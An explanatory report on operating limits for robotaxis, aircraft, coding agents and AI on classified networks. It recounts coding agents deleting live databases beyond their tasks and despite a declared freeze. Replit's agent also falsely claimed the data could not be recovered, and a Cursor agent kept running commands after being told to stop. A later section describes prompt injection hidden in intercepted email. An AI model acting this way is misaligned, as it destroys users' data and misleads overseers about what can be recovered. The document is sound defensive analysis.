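Waymo's main evidence for expanding is its crash record. Over its 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, the company reports 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 91 percent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the same percentages. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

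These are the company's own calculations, but the differences are large enough that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse them. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, 127 million miles of human driving would result in one or two deaths, and a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower.

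The record also has gaps that matter more for a decision to expand. It averages over many versions of the software, any of which may have introduced a new flaw. Most of the miles were driven on city streets, so they are weak evidence about safety on freeways. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Most of Waymo's recalls concerned behaviour of this kind.

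### Cruise: a smaller fleet, then none

In August 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That month one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The cap didn't make each car safer, so it reduced the expected number of accidents roughly in proportion to the service.

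On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to clear the road after such a collision, so it pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had failed to point out the dragging to officials, some of whom probably never saw the full video because of a poor internet connection. Two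 days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city too.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and corrects it. Software can be corrected without bringing the cars in. Cruise changed the program so that a car would stay where it was after an accident like this one. In its filing, it estimated that the old program could have caused a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even the higher rate is only one such collision in 10 million miles, which is 200 times the mileage that California now requires for a testing phase.

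The repair took about five weeks, but Cruise never resumed driverless service. It went back to driving with safety drivers in a few cities and paid penalties for incomplete and false reports to federal authorities. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The accident was therefore not the only cause, though fourteen months without driverless rides probably contributed. A regulator that allows a risky system to operate within limits depends on the operator to report what happens. Once the DMV doubted Cruise's reports, fixing the software was not enough to restore the permits.

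### Waymo's recalls

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over driving behaviour. In three of them, NHTSA's form lists the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100.

| Flaw and date of filing | Cars | What Waymo did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | Further violations and a federal query |
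| Driving into floods on faster roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Narrower operating domain, from 20 April | Pauses in Texas and Georgia |
| Entering freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then an update on 16–29 June | At least 11 more closed-lane incidents |
| Misjudging police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, complete by 6 November | Too early to say |
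| Driving in closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Withdrawal from freeways | No software remedy by late November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the school-bus flaw to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

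Waymo had installed the release on most of its cars by mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on every car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first incident. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the correction. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November and 24 by mid-January, including one on 12 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times'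 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation; the first known incident did not lead to one.

A remote worker's mistake may have caused at least one of the later incidents. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, fixing the driving software alone would not have prevented the incident.

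The Austin schools had asked for a different remedy, keeping the cars off the road when children travel to and from school. NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it would comply in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and the district was still asking in January. Such a limit would have protected the children even if the engineers had not understood the flaw, but it would have stopped Waymo's service throughout the city during some of the busiest hours of the day. Banning the cars only from streets with bus stops during those hours would have disrupted less of the service, if the district had supplied the routes.

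Waymo has responded to flooding by limiting where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo changed the maps and weather controls of all 3,791 cars to exclude more places and weather conditions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing a software remedy when it filed the recall in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo can't avoid every flood using maps unless it knows in advance where water will collect, which it doesn't need to know if it shuts down service in a whole city.

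Waymo's freeway driving offers the clearest comparison of limits and repairs, because the company alternated between them. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began to install an update on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

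According to Rivers's account of the later recall documents, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. A day later a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV banned driverless Waymos from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

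Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, whether or not the software can recognise cones. This limit is also much milder than what happened to Cruise. The DMV had found a fault in Waymo's freeway driving and banned only that. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo continued to operate normally on the state's other streets.

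Further restricting where robotaxis drive could do harm. If Waymo's safety figures are roughly right, taking a human-driven taxi instead makes a serious crash more likely for both the passenger and pedestrians along the way. Waymo's Safety Board made a related comparison before the school-bus recall by looking at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The comparison with human drivers is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off city streets over one rare error. It is a weaker argument on freeways, where Waymo has less experience and where road workers behind cones benefit little from the cars' good average safety elsewhere.

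### The Boeing 737 MAX, where a shared fault took 20 months to correct

Aviation authorities faced a similar choice in March 2019, when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed within five months of the first. The two accidents killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the 387 aircraft in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept them grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, and some other countries waited longer.

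Both crashes centred on a computer program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time. Every MAX had this design flaw, but it became dangerous only when an aircraft's sensor gave false readings. In this respect, the MAX is more like a robotaxi fleet than the usual contrast between machines and software suggests.

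Correcting the aircraft still took far more work. On each one, mechanics had to install new flight-control and display software, move some wiring in the tail controls and test the sensors. A crew then had to fly it without passengers, and pilots needed new simulator training. The aircraft belonged to dozens of airlines, and many of the planes had been in storage for more than a year. Installation accounts for only part of the 20 months, because Boeing also had to redesign the system and regulators had to examine the new design before anyone could use it.

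Waymo could correct 3,067 cars in 12 days because it designs, owns and operates its fleet, can update a car without a mechanic, and doesn't need a federal regulator to approve new software first. But this also meant that fewer outsiders checked the correction. Boeing's revised 737 MAX has not had another accident of the same kind, while Waymo's fixes for school buses and construction zones both needed more work within months. A slower review might have caught the weaknesses, but it would also have left the faulty software in use for longer unless Waymo had kept its cars off the affected roads.

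The MAX also had a defect that varied from one aircraft to the next. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of similar construction. Inspectors spent several hours on each and found loose bolts on some, while others were sound and could return to service. Inspection can separate sound machines from faulty ones in this way when the defect lies in how each was assembled.

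There is no point in sorting faulty cars from sound ones when the flaw is in the driving program, because every car with the same version has it. This also lets investigators learn about the entire fleet from one incident, without waiting for a crash. Waymo recalled its cars over flooding after a single empty car drove into water. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, by contrast, the FAA let the other aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots, although it estimated in its own analysis that without a correction there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

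The disadvantage is that identical cars repeat one another's mistakes. Seven Waymos entered construction lanes on one day in May, and five on one day in April. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but a robotaxi's owner has to spot the first mistake and send the other cars a warning before they arrive.

Waymo can send a change to all its cars within a day, as it did with the flood restrictions, so a bad update could in principle spread just as fast. In practice, Waymo releases updates over days or weeks. The gradual release did not reveal the school-bus flaw early, since the first known incident came after the faulty software was on most of the fleet. Waymo could bar its cars from a road on the day of an incident, but a software fix took weeks to write and nearly two more weeks to install.

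### Recognising the edge and stopping safely

An operating domain protects people only while the car is inside it, and changing conditions can put the car outside it even on a permitted street. Rain may flood a street that was dry when the trip began, or a road crew may put out cones. The car then has to recognise that it has reached its limits, and it needs a safe way to stop.

The California DMV calls such a stop a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state that the car enters automatically when its driving system fails. For an ordinary fault, that may mean pulling over and waiting, but no single manoeuvre is always right. Clearing the lane is normally safer than blocking it, yet in the Cruise accident a person was under the car and the only safe action was to stay still. The software would have had to detect her to select the right manoeuvre.

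On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, and they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than its staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road while they waited. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

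HeadTopics reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Those figures may be inaccurate, but IBTimes UK also describes cars stopping in traffic and causing gridlock.

Remote help works well as long as cars need it at different times. Suppose 20 workers can together answer 500 requests an hour, 25 each, and the fleet normally sends 200. If a power cut raises that to 1,000, then after an hour 500 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait another hour. Each car is following a sensible rule, and one car waiting at a junction is only a nuisance, but several dozen can block the streets that fire engines need. The harm therefore grows faster than the number of cars, which is one of the conditions that justify limiting a fleet's size even if each car is fairly safe.

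Waymo could hire more people for such days, but most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year. It could program the cars to request help less often, and after the power cut it promised an update that would give them information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the gridlock, but it also makes the cars more likely to proceed when they should stop, as they did in the school-bus violations, which came from a feature meant to keep them from obstructing others. Waymo could also send the cars to parking places early in an outage, while most are still moving and the queue for help is short.

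California's 2026 rules require a company to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to give the crews a way to override a car manually. Local officials can also declare an area closed, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This is useful around a burning building, when the cars elsewhere are working normally. It would do less in a power cut across a third of the city, because a car stuck at a junction behind other stalled cars can't leave until somebody moves those cars.

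## Coding agents: separating permissions, data and backups

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Its owner can limit which files, databases and online services it may read or change, much as a robotaxi company limits its cars to certain streets. In the best-known accidents involving coding agents, the agents could change far more than their tasks required.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which wrote code from his descriptions in ordinary language. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which by SaaStr's account held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

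The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that still existed.

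The problem was that the agent had access to live data during development. At the time, Replit's apps used the same database for experiments and for real users, which Lemkin had not realised, so an agent allowed to experiment was also allowed to delete customers' records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days he announced separate databases for development and production (the live service), better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation was in beta that same month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

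Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement. The agent can change the development database freely, but it can read the production database only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database. It first flags any that could remove data and asks the user to approve them.

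Publishing still carries some risk. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the rename when asked, publishing drops the live data in that column. The agent can no longer delete live data by itself, but it can propose a change that would, and a user in a hurry may approve it. Replit also warns that some older apps may still use one database for both development and live data.

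### PocketOS: a token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

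The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token from a file unrelated to the job. An access token works like a password for programs. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

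Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. His most recent other backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to pick up their cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

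Railway recovered the data a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he does not say whether the recovery used them.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. They may both be partly right. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do there. A token limited to the production environment might still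 have been able to delete the production data.

On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the company's API, the interface for software, can be restored within 48 hours. Previously, only deletions made through Railway's website had this protection, although a program can do more damage in a minute than a person can.

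### Amazon's outages and its reply

Amazon's case is more disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, about a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that helps customers track their costs, and Kiro deleted the environment in order to rebuild it. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon usually required.

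Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the outage affected one service in one region, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also began requiring peer review for access to production.

Amazon's reply is largely compatible with the newspaper's account. If the engineer's role had broader permissions than Amazon intended, an agent that inherits the role gets those permissions too. Amazon may well be right that a person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't settle whether agents make it more often. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that they do, but it gave no figures.

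In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including six hours when customers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the phrase was gone before the meeting for which the document was written. *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the briefing note included the phrase "high blast radius".

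Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It says an engineer in that incident followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped, because the engineer made the change, not the agent. The remedy is to limit how much of the website one engineer's change can affect. A senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

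### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS were both given written instructions that should have prevented the deletions. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

A language model receives instructions as text, just as it receives code and error messages. An instruction makes some actions less likely, but no separate program checks the model's actions against it. By contrast, the database enforces permissions. It checks each request against what the agent's credential allows and refuses anything else, regardless of how the agent arrived at the request.

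Instructions are still worth writing, because they reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a good instruction cuts the chance of a destructive mistake from one in 100 tasks to one in 10,000. A person who gives an agent ten tasks a day can then expect one such mistake in nearly three years, instead of one every ten days. But a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day, using the same model and the same instruction, would still have about 100 destructive mistakes a day.

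Whoever writes an instruction also has to anticipate what might go wrong. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but did not mention storage volumes. A token that can only change domains can't be used to delete a volume, even if nobody foresaw that danger.

A product setting can fail if the program that enforces it has a bug. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves.

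Both agents also wrote apologies, which the press quoted widely. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. These explanations could be correct, but the agents wrote them after the event because someone asked, and a log of the commands is much better evidence. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered, so there is little reason to trust its account of why it deleted them.

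### Dividing an agent's permissions

Security engineers had a rule for ordinary programs long before there were coding agents. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions that its task requires. For a coding agent, that means roughly the following steps:

1. Create a separate credential for each task, and let it expire when the task ends. Keep credentials for other tasks where the agent cannot read them.
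2. Make read-only access the default, and add the right to change something only when a task needs it. Reading is not harmless either, since a live database may contain customers' personal details.
3. Give the agent a test copy of the system, with invented data, where it can break things.
4. Keep backups under a different account, whose credentials the agent never holds, and practise restoring from them.
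5. Cap what the agent can spend and how fast it can act. At ten deletions a minute, an agent would need about two hours to delete SaaStr's 1,206 executive records one by one, and somebody might notice. The cap has to count records and not just requests, because one request can delete them all.
6. Require a person's approval for anything irreversible. The system that carries out the action should ask for it, through a channel that the agent cannot use. Crane suggests a text message or an email.

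Separate backups do not make a mistake less likely, but they make it much cheaper.

The PocketOS accident would have gone very differently with these measures in place:

| What happened | What would have happened instead |
|---|---|
| The agent met a mismatched credential in staging and looked for a way to fix it | It has credentials for staging only, so the worst it can do is to wreck the test copy |
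| It used the token for web domains | If it somehow has this token, it can disrupt the company's web addresses, which Crane can set right |
| It asked Railway to delete a volume | Railway asks Crane, who sees that the volume is the live one |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Railway keeps the volume for 48 hours, and Crane needs only minutes to notice the loss |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A nightly backup in another account limits the loss to a day's bookings |

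The damage would not have spread beyond staging. The later measures guard against mistakes that somebody may make in an earlier one, as Amazon did with its engineer's role. Caps on spending or speed would not have helped, because the agent needed only one cheap request.

If Railway could have had only one of these measures, the 48-hour delay would probably have been the best choice. The company could add it for all its customers at once, and it protects even those who choose the wrong token. But it covers only the deletion of a volume. If the agent had instead overwritten the bookings in the database with wrong ones, Crane would have needed a backup.

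### How practitioners limit their agents

The most detailed evidence on ordinary practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025 they ran a 47-question online survey and held 30- to 90-minute interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents. The survey received 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot phase. These systems were used in 26 fields, including finance, healthcare and software.

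In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Most teams (74 percent) rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. About half of the agents serve the company's own employees, and the teams interviewed said they release agents internally first because errors there do less harm. Agents that serve outside customers usually assist an expert, who checks the result. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

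Short runs make sense when small errors add up. If each step independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, a run of ten steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and a run of a hundred steps about 37 percent.

But limiting an agent's steps restricts how long it can go wrong without reducing the harm it can do in any one step. An agent that stops after ten steps but holds a token like Crane's is more dangerous than one that runs for a thousand steps in a test copy. The 68 percent figure therefore does not indicate how many of these systems would have withstood the PocketOS mistake.

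The respondents came largely from events linked to Berkeley and from the researchers' professional networks, and nobody independently checked what they said about their own systems. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed. The study looked mainly at agents that were already in real use. It can't show that control made them succeed, because teams whose agents failed may have used the same methods.

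### Agents that operate laboratory equipment

A database can be restored from a backup, but a broken instrument has to be repaired or replaced. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that help run instruments, search technical records and analyse data at the Advanced Photon Source, a laboratory near Chicago that produces intense X-rays for experiments.

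Du and colleagues say that physical safety limits should be built into the equipment's firmware (the software built into the hardware) or the library of programs that controls it, rather than left to the agent. Where neither enforces a limit, whoever writes the agent's tools must build one in. The agent needs exclusive control of an instrument before it can move anything, it can send only approved kinds of command at a limited rate, and a human operator can override it immediately. The accelerator's control software already marks hardware that another process is modifying and prevents new automated processes from starting on it. They want similar guards around the agent itself.

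They also recommend giving agents a few high-level tools. An agent that needs pictures of a sample should have a tool that accepts the locations and scan steps, then moves the motors, controls the shutter and collects the data in the right order, so the agent can't get the sequence wrong. Similarly, a coding agent that needs to change a domain could have a tool for that instead of a token for the entire account.

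This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's unmanned aircraft, but such a guard is easier to build for a motor than for a database. A motor has a safe range, and a simple program can check whether a command falls within it. Deleting a volume is routine in staging but disastrous in production, so the checking program needs information about which volumes hold important data, and somebody has to keep that information correct. Du and colleagues base their advice on experience with several deployments, but they do not measure how many accidents it prevents.

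### What the limits cost

An agent with read-only access to a live system can find a fault overnight, but the repair has to wait until someone is available. If the agent instead works on a test copy with invented data, the copy may lack the unusual record that causes the fault.

Owners are sometimes tempted to undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a discussion on Replit's user forum, one user accepted the "really good reasons" for separate databases but found them "a little annoying" while an app was changing quickly. Others replied with ways to rejoin the two. This is only one conversation, but it concerns the same platform whose shared database had caused the SaaStr accident.

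Many AI systems can wait for a person's approval without much burden. Among the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66 percent could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background. Approval fatigue, in which people start approving requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones, is a greater problem than the wait.

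If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to judge, its user spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 10,000 would do serious harm, one appears about every 50 days, by which time the user has approved thousands of harmless requests and may well have stopped reading them. If the agent has to ask only about irreversible actions, perhaps twice a day, the user spends half a minute a day and each request stands out. Undo periods and backups further reduce the number of requests, because the actions they make reversible no longer need approval.

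An approval should also cover only the action the person saw. Du and colleagues say an agent's memory of an earlier approval must never replace the record of authorisation.

Permissions also tend to widen over time, because somebody adds a missing permission the same day it stops the work, but nobody removes an unneeded one, since it causes no trouble before an accident. Neither Crane nor Amazon knew how much their credentials allowed. Expiry dates help because someone then has to renew each permission deliberately. Railway now lets AI tools connect with short-lived tokens, and the user chooses which projects a tool may access. Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still use a tool on the wrong project if that tool can change live data.

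SaaStr recommends starting an agent with minimal permissions and extending them as it proves reliable. This is sensible, but proving reliability takes longer than most owners will expect. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a hundred tasks without a failure give only about even odds of a hundred more, which is a poor basis for handing over a live database. The record also applies only to the model that produced it. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked well before, and that some teams keep the old model running for this reason. An owner who changes the model should therefore go back to the narrower permissions and test the agent again.

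## AI on disconnected and classified networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, which limits what can enter or leave it, whereas permissions limit what an agent may change inside it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have kept secret files on such networks for decades, and since 2024 some have also run large language models on them. Even if someone tricks a model on one of these networks, it has no connection through which to send secrets to outsiders.

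### How a commercial model gets onto a closed network

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network so that US intelligence agencies could use it on top-secret material. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet (Manson, 2024, Bloomberg). The agencies wanted help with the growing volume of classified information but worried about leaks and hackers. Microsoft installed the model along with the "key elements that support it", according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Creates Top Secret Generative AI Service for U.S. Spies*. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, as McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*.

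Besides its weights, a model on an isolated network needs software to run it, any filters that screen questions and answers, a way to search the documents it will work on, and its own AI chips inside the network boundary. The agency pays for these chips even when they are idle, because it cannot share them with millions of other customers as users of an ordinary hosted model do.

Staff with security clearances run the system from then on. They may work for the agency or for the company that owns the data centre, and they need not include anyone from the company that trained the model. New versions arrive as files, on a disk or through a guarded transfer point, and the staff check and test them before putting them into service. Isolated copies therefore tend to be out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public about 14 months before Microsoft's announcement, and it released a successor,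 GPT-4o, six days after Manson's report.

Anything that depends on the internet stops working. The model can't search the web or use online services, and a coding agent can't download the free software packages on which most programs rely. The model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. Microsoft also prevented its copy of the model from learning from the analysts' questions, so that it could not later reveal them to someone else.

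In the summer of 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) wrote that his company had been the first developer of leading models to deploy them on the government's classified networks. Officials used its model Claude there for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. His claim is compatible with Microsoft's, because Microsoft, not the developer OpenAI, had installed GPT-4.

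OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the department's classified networks at the end of February 2026, just as the department was breaking with Anthropic. OpenAI said it would keep running its own safety systems there and that its employees with clearances would stay involved. A network's owner can thus keep the network off the internet and still give the model maker's staff access.

### What an air gap stops, and what comes in with the model

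An air gap works well against outsiders. A stranger with a stolen password can use a hosted model from anywhere, but using an isolated one requires getting into a guarded building or recruiting someone who works there. Outsiders can't probe the model with thousands of questions, which is why Lohn expected a classified server to make the model harder to copy. Nobody can plant instructions on a web page for the model to find. The analysts' own questions, which may be as secret as the documents, never reach the model's maker.

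The model makes the same errors on a secret network as on the public internet, including inventing sources, but fewer people can notice them there. When Microsoft made its announcement, The Stack noted that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, did not sound enthusiastic about the technology.

Prompt injection remains possible on an air-gapped network because intelligence agencies read other people's messages. A foreign service that expects an agency to intercept its email can hide instructions in the email for any AI model that reads it. The air gap stops the model from sending anything back, but the model might still follow an instruction to leave a planned attack out of its summary.

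Isolating a network does not stop insiders who already have access to it. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, took secrets from a classified network and shared them in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. He had to find the documents himself, but a model that can search and summarise a whole archive would save the next insider a lot of time, unless it can open only the documents that the person asking may read. Owners of isolated networks therefore need, as much as anyone else, the separation of permissions that protects users of coding agents.

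A model copied onto an isolated network also still has its flaws, and they are harder to find and repair there. Millions of public users may uncover in a week a flaw that a few thousand analysts would not notice for months. When the developer corrects the public version, the isolated copy keeps the flaw until someone installs the new version.

The maker loses most of its ability to help:

| | Model hosted by its maker | Copy on an isolated network |
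|---|---|---|
| Who can see questions and answers | The maker | The network's owner |
| Who can switch it off | The maker, often within hours | The network's owner |
| How a correction arrives | The maker changes its own servers | Staff bring in new files, test them and approve them |
| Who notices misuse | The maker's monitoring, if it works | Only the owner's, if there is any |

An owner who installs an isolated copy has to take over the monitoring that a company like OpenAI would otherwise do. This is harder than it looks, because the company relies on other AI systems and on people who know how the model tends to go wrong. The owner gets neither with the model's weights unless the contract provides for them.

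### Who controls the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 over how the department could use Claude. The department wanted "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to the opening lines of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the department held that it must decide for itself what its AI tools can safely do.

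The air gap made this disagreement harder to settle because Anthropic could not see whether anyone on a classified system was using Claude for surveillance. It could only write its limits into the contract and train Claude to refuse, and the department objected to both.

President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger the government's systems. They ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, under two laws, and both cases raised the question of how much control a developer keeps over a copy of its model after delivering it.

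Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April filing in which Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it has no visibility into its models after deployment, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". The company added that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, had already testified in the California case that the Pentagon misunderstood how the company's tools work on such networks. Anthropic says that even an update needs the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

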